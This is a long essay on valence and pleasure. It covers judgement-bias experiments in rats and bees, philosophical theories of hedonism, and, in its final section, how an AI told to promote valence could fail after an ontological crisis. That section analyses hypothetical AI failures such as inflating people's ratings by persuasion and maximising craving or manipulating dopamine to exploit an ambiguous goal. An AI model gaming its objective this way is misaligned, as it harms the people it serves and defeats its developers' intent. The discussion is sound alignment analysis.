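Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so Michael Mendl, Charlotte Burn and Elizabeth Paul proposed in 2010 to place them on the circumplex by studying their decisions. As Carranza-Pinedo explains in *Rethinking Core Affect*, they suggested that animals have two systems, one for acquiring rewards and one for avoiding punishment. An animal moves from a gloomy state to an excited one as the reward system becomes more active, and from a relaxed state to a fearful one as the punishment system does.

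These two lines are the diagonals of the circumplex, like the axes that Watson and Tellegen preferred. If we ignore the units, valence is the activity of the reward system minus that of the punishment system, and arousal is the sum of the two. An animal with a reward activity of 3 and a punishment activity of 1 has a valence of 2 and an arousal of 4. If the activities are swapped, its valence is −2 and its arousal is still 4. Valence would then be like a company's profit, a real quantity worth knowing that is the difference between two others with their own causes.

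The framework predicts that excited animals will expect rewards but gloomy ones will not, and that fearful animals will expect punishment but relaxed ones will not. Researchers can check this with a judgement-bias test, which measures how an animal responds to an ambiguous signal. The test is based on research showing that anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information unfavourably.

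### Pessimistic rats and bees

The first judgement-bias experiment, in 2004, used rats. The researchers trained them to press a lever after one tone to get a food pellet, and to leave it alone after another to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. Some of the rats then lived in unpredictable housing, where on any day they might find damp bedding, a tilted cage or a stranger. After nine days, the researchers began to play tones with frequencies between the two the rats had learned.

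The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, though the difference was not statistically significant. They showed no sign of expecting the noise more, so in the framework's terms they were gloomy rather than fearful. Judging from the statistics, there were only nine rats.

Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, counts more than 200 judgement-bias studies since then, on mammals, birds, fish, cephalopods and insects. Pooled results from 71 studies of 22 species support the prediction, but the average effect is small. The evidence from invertebrates is thin. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* lists only honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

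A slow response to an ambiguous signal could also mean that an animal is tired, distracted or not hungry. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* makes a similar objection to an experiment in which bumblebees flew sooner to ambiguous flowers after an unexpected droplet of sugar solution. The sugar may simply have increased their motivation to feed.

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, avoided this problem by making bumblebees choose between two places. A bee might learn that a blue screen meant strong sugar solution (50%) in the left chamber, and that a green screen meant weak solution (30%) in the right one. The wrong chamber contained only water. Once a bee had chosen correctly in at least 80% of its last 20 training trials, it saw five colours ranging from blue to green.

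Before each test, the researchers shook 16 of the bees for a minute and briefly trapped another 16 under a sponge, to simulate predator attacks. They left 16 more alone. According to the fitted model, when the colour was exactly in the middle, a typical undisturbed bee had a 66% chance of choosing the chamber for strong solution, compared with 31% for a shaken bee and 36% for a trapped one.

Loss of appetite is an unlikely explanation, because every bee made a choice in every test, and other bees drank at about the same rate after the same treatment. The trapped bees also chose faster than the undisturbed ones, so measuring speed alone might have made them seem optimistic. One weakness is that the experimenter knew which bees had received which treatment.

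### Expecting, approaching and feeling

Carranza-Pinedo warns against equating positive valence with approach. Some animals approach predators to inspect them, and animals that take more risks when foraging also tend to be more anxious and aggressive. Carranza-Pinedo would add a third dimension, dominance, which resembles Osgood's potency and reflects how capable an animal takes itself to be of getting a reward or overcoming a threat. A bold animal might approach a strange object because it feels in control, while a contented one might approach it because it feels good.

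The bumblebee experiment can distinguish expectation from approach because a bee approached something whichever chamber it chose. Procenko and colleagues calculated that the stressed bees behaved as if the chance of strong solution had fallen from 50% to 6%, or to 18% if stress had also made the two solutions equally attractive. In either case, the model describes a change in what the bees expected. Expectations can change without a change in feeling, so the experiment does not show whether the bees felt worse.

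The rats' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Those in unpredictable housing had become more pessimistic about food, but they drank as much sugar solution as the others, so they showed no measured loss of interest in a sweet taste.

*Animal affect and decision-making* (Mendl and Paul, 2020) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and positive affect as the state that follows a reward, a signal of one, or the absence of an expected punishment. On this definition, almost any animal that learns from rewards has valence. But the definition covers what Berridge calls wanting as well as liking, so we cannot use it to determine whether the animal enjoys what it works for. Mendl and Paul make no claim about conscious feelings, and Mendl leaves open whether bees feel anything.

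### From universality to a natural kind

Valence could be universal without a shared mechanism, because every animal has to sort what helps it from what harms it. Similarly, every animal eats, and presumably every language has a word for food, but grass, krill and cheese are all food because of what animals do with them, not because they belong to one chemical kind. Valence could also be universal because animals share a mechanism for it, or it could only appear universal because the people who study feelings habitually evaluate everything.

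Mammals plausibly share a mechanism for valence, given the homologous circuits Panksepp described, but the ancestors of insects and mammals separated more than 500 million years ago. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* reports that bees' optimism after a surprise reward depends on dopamine. This is suggestive, but dopamine affects wanting more clearly than liking in rats, and two lineages can independently evolve the same use for a chemical.

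Biologists distinguish inheritance from independent evolution by looking for shared details that the function does not require. People and octopuses both have eyes with a lens and a retina. In people, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind, which is one reason to think the two kinds of eye evolved separately. If a set of drugs had the same odd side effects on judgement in bees and rats, that would be evidence that both inherited valence from a common ancestor.

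*Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* explains why unrelated animals might need a similar pessimistic bias. An animal that has recently suffered several bad events has reason to expect more, so it should be cautious when a signal is unclear. Different species could meet this need through different mechanisms, and these could be as simple as the nematode's switching neuron, which can reverse approach and avoidance. If the need explains the bias, animals should become less pessimistic after a bad event that makes another one less likely. If they remain just as pessimistic when it doesn't help them, they may be relying on an inherited mechanism.

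Some researchers deliberately define valence without specifying the mechanism that produces it. *Unexpected appetitive events promote positive affective state in juvenile European sea bass* describes valence as one of several "emotion primitives", general features of emotion that researchers can look for in any species without assuming that the species resembles humans. A fish that meets such a definition has something that functions as valence does in people, though the mechanism may be different.

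The third explanation, a habit of evaluating, fits Osgood's results well, since his participants found it natural to call boulders good or bad. The Himba listeners are some evidence against it, because they conveyed valence without being given a scale. Rats and bees have no vocabulary of praise and blame, so their behaviour cannot come from a habit of speech. But the experimenters do have that vocabulary, and they decide which housing is bad and usually offer the animal only a better outcome and a worse one. An animal with several separate kinds of expectation could therefore still show only one dimension.

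The treatment and the test in these experiments often concern different things. Shaking the bees, which simulates an attack, changed what they expected about sugar. Damp bedding and strange companions changed what the rats expected about food. This would not happen if each kind of trouble affected only expectations about that kind of trouble, so the results support functional unity for negative states.

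The bees that became optimistic after sugar were also tested on a choice about sugar, so we can learn little from them about whether different pleasures work alike. A better example is a 2012 experiment by Rafal Rygula and colleagues, in which rats that chirped when tickled were more likely than rats that were only handled to treat an ambiguous tone as a sign of food. Researchers could extend this by teaching rats that one tone leads to food and another to a playmate. If tickling made the rats more hopeful about play but not food, and a good meal did the reverse, the two pleasures would have separate effects on expectation. If each made the rats equally hopeful about both, the two pleasures would share at least this effect of valence.

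## What "pleasure" refers to if valence is several properties

Suppose an experiment found that tickling makes rats hopeful only about play and a meal makes them hopeful only about food, and that no other test revealed anything the two pleasures share. Psychologists could stop using the word "pleasure" and study each property separately. Hedonists could not do this so easily, because they hold that pleasure is good. If the word picks out no single property, they have to explain what they think is good.

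In a workshop paper, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp divides hedonism about well-being into the claim that only pleasant experiences are good for anyone and the claim that their pleasantness is what makes them good. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by holding that pleasant experiences are good because they satisfy people's desires. If valence is several properties, that threatens the second claim more, because the second claim needs a property of pleasantness to explain why these experiences are good.

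### The heterogeneity problem

In 1984, Derek Parfit compared several very different pleasures, such as quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, working out an intellectual puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy, and said that they "do not contain any distinctive common quality". In *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, Broi (2022) describes this heterogeneity problem as a conflict between two intuitions. Pleasant experiences should have something in common, since people call them all pleasant, but people who introspect seem to find no shared quality.

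People disagree about whether introspection reveals a feeling common to different pleasures. Ole Martin Moen compares the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story, and detects "perhaps a certain kind of positive buzz" in all three. Broi doubts that more introspection will settle the disagreement. Failing to find a common feeling is also weak evidence that there isn't one. For example, a strawberry's flavour combines taste and smell, but people can't separate the two by paying attention to it. People who gradually lose their sense of smell often complain first that they can't taste anything.

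### Felt qualities

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Ben Bramble defends the simplest version, that all pleasant experiences contain the same distinctive feeling. In his view, sunbathing and drinking a cold beer both contain many tiny pleasant feelings, scattered through the experience and almost imperceptible individually. This would explain why people cannot find the common feeling, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Broi objects that Bramble has no independent evidence for these tiny feelings.

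Other felt-quality theorists deny that pleasantness is a separate ingredient. Shelly Kagan compares it to loudness. A bell and a car horn sound different, but a listener can rank them by volume. In his 2003 paper, Crisp replied that people can hear what two loud sounds have in common but find no such common property in pleasures. At that time, he preferred to explain pleasure in terms of desire.

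Crisp later changed his mind. In his 2006 book, he compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue are two specific ways of being coloured, not mixtures of colouredness and something else. Similarly, the warmth of the sun and the taste of lemonade could be two specific ways of feeling enjoyable.

In a review of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, Heathwood objects that this does not explain why some feelings are enjoyable and others are not. It seems reasonable to ask why sweet tastes are enjoyable and bitter ones usually aren't, but odd to ask why red is a colour. Heathwood also describes a professional wine taster who no longer enjoys the wine after the hundredth sip but can still classify it correctly. The taste seems the same, so its pleasantness cannot be part of it. This is a good objection to Crisp, but Bramble could reply that the taste has stayed and the separate pleasant feelings have gone.

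Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, suggests that if no single feeling unites pleasures, felt-quality theorists should conclude that there are several pleasant feelings. Of these theories, this one comes closest to the possibility that valence is several properties.

### Attitudes and desires

Attitude theories hold that pleasures are alike in how people respond to them. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure only if the person wants it for its own sake. Wanting it for another reason is not enough. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting a pleasure.

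Wanting a sensation for its own sake is still not enough to make it a pleasure. Heathwood imagines craving a sugary breakfast cereal he loved as a child, then finding it much too sweet. He wanted that taste for its own sake, but he does not want it now that he has it. In his final version, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person wants, for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring at that time.

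On this version, a massage and the smell of bread can both be pleasant yet feel completely different. It also explains why pleasure and displeasure are opposites, since wanting something to happen is the opposite of wanting it not to happen. Felt-quality theorists need another explanation, because most pairs of sensations, such as two notes on different instruments, are not opposites. Moen offers one in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, proposing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary.

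The philosopher Fred Feldman explains pleasure by a different attitude, taking pleasure in something. He objects to desire theories by describing a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist really favours the sensation for itself, he likes it and so finds it pleasant, even if that seems strange to the rest of us. Heathwood gives the example of his mother, who finds vindaloo painful but would be wrong to conclude that he does not enjoy it.

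The reply depends on what "desire" means. Heathwood uses it for any favourable attitude, a mental "thumbs up", not only an urge to get something. If desire meant what Berridge calls wanting, the scientist could clearly want the dizziness without liking it. But a sense of "desire" that is closer to liking is less useful for explaining what liking is.

Pallies and Dietz raise a more general problem in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*. If the favourable attitude has no feeling of its own, two people's experiences could feel exactly the same while one person enjoyed himself and the other suffered. If the attitude does have a feeling, the theorist has to say whether it feels the same in every pleasure, and the heterogeneity problem returns. Eden Lin accepts that the attitude has a feeling. He argues in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* that pleasures are therefore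 pleasures because of both how they feel and how they relate to people's attitudes. He also argues that the heterogeneity problem does not refute theories based on feeling.

### What brain science could change

Even if the pleasures of dinner and play depend on different circuits, Heathwood's theory could still be true, provided that people take the same attitude towards both. But scientists might find that favouring a taste and favouring a game are different states too, in which case the heterogeneity problem would also apply to desire.

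Felt-quality theories are also compatible with pleasure having several mechanisms in the brain. Labukt finds no clear scientific evidence that pleasures lack a shared felt quality. To refute Bramble with brain scans, a critic would have to show that experiences produced by such different mechanisms cannot contain the same feeling, and nobody knows enough about how brains produce feelings to show this.

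Broi's recommended approach depends much more on brain science. He starts from properties people associate with pleasure: they are conscious of it, it feels a certain way, they want it, they judge it positively, and it seems good in itself. Following Boyd, he then asks whether one mechanism explains why these properties occur together. If none does, Broi suggests looking for neighbouring natural kinds that overlap with what people call pleasure and could explain why it seemed to be a single thing.

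### Learning a word from samples

People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew what distinguished it from other metals. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how this was possible. Speakers had samples of gold, and they used the word for whatever was the same substance as those samples. The description "yellow metal" helped them recognise gold but did not define it. So pyrite, or fool's gold, was never gold, even when nobody could tell the two apart.

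"Pleasure" might work the same way. Children learn words like "nice" and "fun" from samples such as cake, tickling and company. "Pleasure" would then refer to whatever property the samples share, which neuroscientists could discover.

This works smoothly only if the samples share the relevant property. Putnam discussed jade, which the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 to be two chemically different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. People went on calling both of them jade. They could instead have reserved the word for nephrite, which Chinese craftsmen had carved for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that people's earlier use of the word didn't force them to choose either option.

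People could simply decide how to use the word "jade", with few practical consequences. Hedonists can also decide what to call pleasure, but their decision doesn't make an experience good or worthless. An account of what "pleasure" refers to must therefore also identify something that could plausibly be good.

### One property or any of several

Suppose dinner is pleasant because of one property, savour, and play is pleasant because of another, glee. "Pleasure" might refer to whichever is more common in the samples from which people learned the word. The word "gold" is a precedent for ignoring a minority of samples. If a few of the nuggets from which people learned it were pyrite, that did not make pyrite a kind of gold.

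But if savour is the more common property, the fun of playing with a child is not pleasure, and a hedonist has to conclude that it has no value in itself. The only reason would be that the people who taught us the word ate more often than they played. In a more playful community, "pleasure" would refer to glee, and hedonists would think glee was the only good, but whether play is good should not depend on how often people eat.

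A hedonist could avoid this by treating pleasure like jade, so that an experience is pleasant if it has either savour or glee. Both dinner and play would then count. But the hedonist would need a reason to include those two properties and leave out others, such as the interest people take in a sad film. If the reason is that savour and glee have the same effects or feel alike, then those effects or that feeling determines what counts as pleasure.

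A hedonist with a satisfactory list still has more than one good to defend. Alwood (2017) argues in *How Pleasures Make Life Better* that felt-quality theorists who accept heterogeneity are committed to distinct kinds of pleasure, each of which makes life better independently of the others.

### The role or the feeling

"Poison" refers to arsenic, snake venom and many other substances that have little in common chemically but are all poisons because of what they do. "Pleasure" might similarly refer to any state that plays a certain role in learning and choice. On this view, the word covers both savour and glee if they play the same role. The view also explains why Carruthers can treat valence as one thing whatever mechanisms produce it.

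A state could play this role without feeling like anything, which is a problem for hedonists. The gut's unconscious reward signals, for example, can affect what a person chooses to eat. On this answer, such signals might be pleasures, and a hedonist would then have to count them as good for someone who never felt them. Broi mentions that some people might accept this. But most people who find hedonism attractive do so because it seems obvious that feeling good is good, and that reason does not apply to a signal nobody feels.

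The hedonist can instead say that "pleasure" refers to how pleasant experiences feel. Kripke gave a reason to think that words for feelings do not work like "gold". Heat can exist without anyone feeling hot, because the sensation of heat is only how people detect it, but anything that feels like pain is pain. If pleasure is like pain in this respect, nothing scientists discover about its causes could show that an experience that feels pleasant is not pleasant.

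This answer fits hedonism best, but it brings back the heterogeneity problem. If savour and glee both produce the same pleasant feeling, valence is not fragmented in the sense that matters to a hedonist. If they feel different, the hedonist still has to say which feelings count as pleasures.

Labukt considers whether several pleasant feelings could be united by all being good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants them. The claim that pleasure is good would then be nearly trivial, since goodness is what makes a feeling a pleasure. Hedonism would still be a substantial claim, because it implies that knowledge and friendship are not good in themselves. But hedonists could no longer use pleasantness to explain why pleasures are good, which Crisp's definition requires them to do.

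### Nothing at all

Some words turn out to refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, but no such substance exists. In *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, Feldman similarly denies that there is a uniform sensation of pleasure. If hedonism is the view that only this sensation is good, he says, it follows that "nothing intrinsically good has ever happened". He takes this as a reason to define pleasure differently rather than to accept that conclusion.

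Pleasure is more like jade, which turned out to be two minerals, than like phlogiston. Chemists had a theory that phlogiston explained burning but no samples of it, whereas people have many samples of pleasure and largely agree about which experiences are pleasant. Learning that these experiences have several causes, or involve several feelings, would show that anyone who thought pleasure was one property was wrong, but not that nobody had ever enjoyed anything. "Pleasure" would fail to refer only if being one property were essential to what people mean by the word, and most people have no opinion about whether pleasure is a single property.

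### Partial reference

If nothing determines whether "pleasure" refers to savour or glee, it may refer partly to each. Hartry Field proposed this kind of reference in 1973 to explain what Newton meant by "mass". In relativity theory, rest mass is the same for all observers, but relativistic mass increases with speed. Newton believed that an object's mass was the same for all observers, which is true only of rest mass. He also believed that momentum was mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

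Partial reference plausibly describes how people might use "pleasure" before anyone knows about savour and glee, but it helps a hedonist less than one might expect. "Only pleasure is good" could mean that only savour is good or that only glee is. If both are good, the sentence is false on both readings, and so it is simply false. To say that both are good, the hedonist has to name both properties instead of using the ambiguous word "pleasure".

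### Choosing between two evenings

Hedonists also want to say which of two options contains more pleasure. Suppose a parent can spend the evening on a long dinner followed by a short game (option A) or a quick dinner followed by a long game (option B).

| | Savour | Glee | Total with equal weights | Total if glee counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Option B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

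If a unit of savour is worth as much as a unit of glee, A is better by 10 to 9. If glee counts double, B is better by 15 to 12. If a unit of glee is worth *w* units of savour, A is worth 8 + 2*w* and B is worth 3 + 6*w*, which are equal when *w* is 1.25. Scientists could measure savour and glee perfectly and still not know whether *w* was above or below 1.25.

Equal weights are not neutral, because the totals they give depend on the units. If researchers recorded glee in units half the size, the same evenings would contain 4 and 12 units of it. B would then have the higher total, 15 to 12, though the evenings had not changed.

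The answers about reference have different consequences for this choice:

| What "pleasure" refers to | Which evening contains more pleasure |
|---|---|
| Savour, as the more common property | A, by 8 to 3 |
| Either property | Depends on the weights |
| A role in learning and choice | Depends on how strongly each property affects learning and choice |
| A shared feeling | Depends on how much each property adds to the feeling |
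| Nothing | Neither |
| Partly savour and partly glee | No answer: A on one reading, B on the other |

Some comparisons do not need weights. An evening with 9 units of savour and 7 of glee would be better than both A and B as long as each property has some value. But many everyday choices trade some of one pleasure for more of another.

Researchers might try to infer the weights from people's choices. If one parent would give up two units of savour for one of glee, that parent's rate is 2. Another parent's rate might be 1. Scientists could discover both rates, and a hedonist could say that each is correct for the parent who has it. But if the value of a pleasure depends on how much someone wants it, the hedonist has adopted something close to Heathwood's desire theory. And if glee is good because of how it feels, people can want it more or less than it deserves. For example, dopamine can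 make an animal work harder for a reward without making the animal like it more.

Comparing different people is harder. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) imagines that Bob and Bob\* would make all the same choices, although Bob hates nearly everything and Bob\* loves nearly everything. If Bob values running at −2 and television at −5, and Bob\* values them at 8 and 5, both will go running. Their choices show the order of their desires but not whether they are choosing between two pleasures or two miseries. Williams therefore uses how pleasant or unpleasant things feel to help determine how strong a person's desires are. If those feelings consist of savour and glee in different proportions, we still have to decide how much each counts before comparing Bob with Bob\*.

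Researchers can measure how to weight two things when both contribute to a third quantity. A gram of fat provides about nine kilocalories and a gram of carbohydrate about four, so a nutritionist interested only in energy can weight them accordingly. If savour and glee both contributed to one felt quality of pleasantness, researchers could in principle discover their weights by finding out how much of that quality a unit of each produced. If there is no such quality, choosing the weights requires a judgment about how much each pleasure matters, and more precise measurements of savour and glee will not replace that judgment.

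### Refuted or pluralist

*Value Pluralism*, an encyclopedia article, defines pluralism as the view that there are several values, none of which reduces to another or to a single higher value. Alwood thinks felt-quality theorists who accept heterogeneity become pluralists and can no longer consistently be hedonists. Whether this is right depends partly on how strictly one defines hedonism. Crisp's first claim can hold even if valence is several properties, because pleasant experiences could still be the only things good for people. His second claim has to change, because savour would make some experiences good and glee would make others good.

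The result would be a pluralist theory that still gives value only to pleasures. It seems fair to call this a kind of hedonism, since it differs from traditional hedonism in very few cases. Dinner and play would still count as good, and an unenjoyed achievement would still not be good in itself.

However, this theory would be less simple. Traditional hedonists can say that a parent who correctly chooses A gets more of the only thing that matters. On the pluralist version, the parent gives up four units of glee, and the extra savour does not replace them, even if it is worth more. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* mentions that this may imply that in some situations people have reason for regret whatever they do.

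Pluralism also has an advantage in a case Crisp describes, in which a soul must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If there is one kind of pleasure and only its amount matters, a long enough oyster life would seem better. Crisp, however, argues that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's enjoyment. Heathwood finds this hard to believe of a psychological quantity, and points out that the oyster's life is unattractive partly because it lacks variety.

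Labukt observes that a hedonist who recognises several kinds of pleasure can say that variety, or a balance between them, is valuable. Eighty years of enjoying a warm bath could then be worse than eighty years of varied activities with the same total enjoyment. Labukt acknowledges that this view doesn't follow from there being several kinds of pleasure. The hedonist would have to argue for it separately.

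Once hedonists accept two basic goods, critics can also ask why they stop there. If savour and glee are both good despite having nothing in common, knowledge might be good too, without resembling either. A hedonist can reply that savour and glee are both ways of feeling good, while knowledge is not, but this reply assumes that the two feelings have something in common.

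## Guiding an AI by hedonic terms when its model of the mind changes

A hedonist who learns that enjoying dinner and enjoying play involve two different properties can take years to decide which one is good, but an AI already acting on an instruction to promote pleasure would have to decide before it could plan anything.

Suppose a company builds an AI to promote positive valence. The AI learns what the term means from millions of reports in which people rate how pleasant their experiences were, and its model of each person has one variable for valence. Later it finds a model that predicts people better, with variables for liking, wanting and the activity of several circuits, but none for valence. The AI's goal now refers to something its model does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology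 is the set of states and objects in its model of the world.

Most current AI systems do not have a goal like this. Companies train language models to predict text and then give responses that people or automated graders rate highly. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes hypothetical AIs that value states of the world from the reinforcement learners of its day, which only maximised expected reward. But a current system can use a learned concept of pleasure when someone asks it for advice about happiness.

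### What could happen without a translation

The simplest failure is that the AI stops working. *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. It stops working when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, which has no coins in it. Pain and pleasure raise the same difficulty, because a list of particles and their positions does not include how much pain someone is in.

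An AI might instead keep its old model. *Ontology identification* describes an AI that must make diamonds, defined as carbon atoms each bound to four others, but can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the AI concludes that it lives in an atomic universe where a giant computer is simulating nuclear physics. It then tries to make diamonds in that outer universe and ignores the ones around it. Similarly, an AI that recognised pleasure only as a basic valence variable might act on the remote possibility that such a variable exists, and neglect the pleasures of actual people.

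Developers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by what the AI observes, such as people's ratings, since these do not change when its model of the mind does. But de Blanc objects that such signals are only a proxy for what people want the AI to achieve. An AI that maximised ratings could do just as well by persuading people to give higher ones.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

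The method that de Blanc proposes has five steps:

1. Describe each model as a finite set of hidden states. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A further table gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Look for a map from the new states to the old ones, and a second map in the opposite direction. A new state may correspond to one old state with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3.
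3. Use each model to simulate the other. For example, translate a new state into the old model, predict what an action will do there, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Compare the predicted observations too.
4. Measure the mismatches by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
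5. Give each new state the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer started with random maps between the two models and repeatedly made small improvements. In the best of ten runs, each end of the old corridor matched the same end of the new one, and the new middle cell matched the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. Only the right end of the new corridor had any value, as one would hope.

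The uncertainty about the middle cell did no harm, because both old cells it matched were worth nothing. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the middle cell would have been worth about half as much as that cell.

A goal of promoting valence could easily have this problem. Someone who craves a drug they no longer enjoy pursues it as if it were very pleasant, but may report no pleasure from it. If the map matched this state equally to two old states, one with a valence of 10 and the other with a valence of 0, the craving would get a value of 5 only because neither old state fit it well.

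The method works only when both models have finitely many states and the same possible observations and actions, and it is too slow for large models. It also matches states by what they predict, not by what made them valuable, so how an experience feels would affect the translation only if it changed what the AI observed.

### Rescuing a goal

A separate question is whether to keep valuing something after learning what it consists of. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people usually should. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic part of the universe, or they could accept that heat is this motion and keep valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends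 the second response as a default, and applies it to people who wonder what the point of happiness is if it is "just neurons firing".

This is good advice if valence is one property made of neurons, but it does not settle what to do if valence is several properties. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, in which people have valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as if they were the same thing. By default, both would remain valuable, but people might reasonably change their minds about one of them, and the essay gives no rule for deciding.

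Yudkowsky also separates feelings from the theories people build on them. Suppose people thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. If they learned that caloric does not exist, they could return to their original feelings about warmth and start again, without having to look for the nearest thing to caloric. The belief that pleasure is a single quantity may be such a theory. If so, the AI should go back to how people responded to particular experiences, which it could do only if its developers had kept those responses and not just the scores.

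One objection is that there may be no principled way to translate human values. *Ontological crisis in humans* points out that people's everyday models of the world are a hodgepodge produced by evolution, and asks why it couldn't be right to conclude that nothing has value. A commenter adds that finding out something isn't real is harder to deal with than finding out it has parts.

Yudkowsky answers that someone who stops valuing warmth and someone who values moving particles can both be consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer either. He appeals instead to the intuition that it would not be sensible to end up valuing nothing. He admits that this argument relies on the word "should", which may need rescuing too. The argument seems good enough for people, who already have feelings to appeal to, but an AI would have nothing similar unless its developers had provided it.

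*Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that writers on this subject tend to choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor, the diamonds and the warmth are all examples of this kind. Valence is harder, because even a complete account of liking and wanting might leave people unsure which of the two they had valued.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that heat as people experience it is basic, and that particle motion is only a model of it. The objection is more persuasive for pleasure than for heat, for the reason Kripke gave about pain. If pleasure is a feeling, a new model that omits the feeling is incomplete, and the AI should not assume that liking or wanting has replaced pleasure.

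### Two readings of valence

People usually like what they want. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people how much they wanted and how much they liked various everyday items, and the two ratings correlated at 0.79. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the most prominent case in which wanting and liking differ.

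Suppose liking and wanting always changed by the same amount in the AI's training data. The AI could then read "valence" as liking, or as half liking plus half wanting, and both readings would fit the data perfectly. The table uses invented numbers for the changes to show what happens outside the training data.

| Event | Liking | Wanting | Liking only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good dinner | +6 | +6 | 6 | 6 |
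| Game with a child | +8 | +8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug that increases only wanting | 0 | +10 | 0 | 5 |
| Drug that increases liking but reduces motivation | +10 | −6 | 10 | 2 |

Real data are less tidy, but the two readings would still be hard to tell apart. If liking and wanting vary equally widely and correlate at 0.79, the two readings correlate at √((1 + 0.79) / 2), or about 0.95. Errors in people's reports could easily hide the remaining difference.

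Better experiments can separate liking from wanting. After the first ratings, Weber's participants played a game in which they won half of the items. Wanting then fell for the items they had won, but liking stayed the same. For the items they had lost, liking fell and wanting stayed the same. An AI could learn from such data that liking and wanting are different, but it could not learn which of them "valence" meant unless people also reported their valence when the two changed differently.

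The drug that increases only wanting is a simplified version of what dopamine stimulation does to rats. The evidence from people is less clear. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* found that blocking opioid receptors reduced how much people said they wanted everyday items. But in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, drugs that block dopamine or opioid receptors affected the physical effort people made for rewards, not their ratings of wanting or liking.

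In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls regards cases where wanting and liking differ as exceptions, often caused by artificial interference with dopamine. Psychologists therefore have good reason not to exaggerate how often the two differ. This is less reassuring with a powerful AI, which might interfere with dopamine if doing so improved its score.

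### Why optimisation finds the difference

An AI that only predicted how much people would enjoy their evenings could use the wrong reading for years without making a serious mistake, but one that chose actions to maximise valence would be more likely to find the cases where the reading fails.

Suppose the AI has 10 units of effort to spend. It can use each unit to provide ordinary pleasures, which increase both liking and wanting by 1, or to increase wanting alone by 4. On the half-and-half reading, spending all 10 units on ordinary pleasures would score 10, while spending them on wanting alone would score 20. So the AI would spend all its effort on making people crave things. It would exploit the flaw in its definition just by trying to get a high score, even if it wasn't looking for a flaw.

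The problem remains when the AI is unsure which reading is right. Suppose it is 90% confident that valence is liking and 10% confident in the half-and-half reading. Something that increased wanting alone by 1,000 would have an expected score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 500 = 50, while an ordinary pleasure that increased both by 10 would score only 10. This is one reason for an AI to ask people about an ambiguity, as *Ontology identification* recommends, instead of optimising a mixture of the possible meanings.

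### What the AI could learn from people

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions under which a hidden variable in one model must have a counterpart in another model that makes the same predictions. You must be able to work out the variable's value from each part of the evidence alone, and once you know that value, learning about one part must not help you predict the others. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both. You can work it out from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict those of a distant one.

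Valence might meet the conditions in ordinary life if people's expressions revealed their liking, their efforts revealed their wanting, and the two were always equal. But then both readings of valence would meet the conditions, because they would always give the same number. The guarantee covers only observations that the two models agree on, which may not include the effects of a new drug. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that variables meeting the conditions do not always exist.

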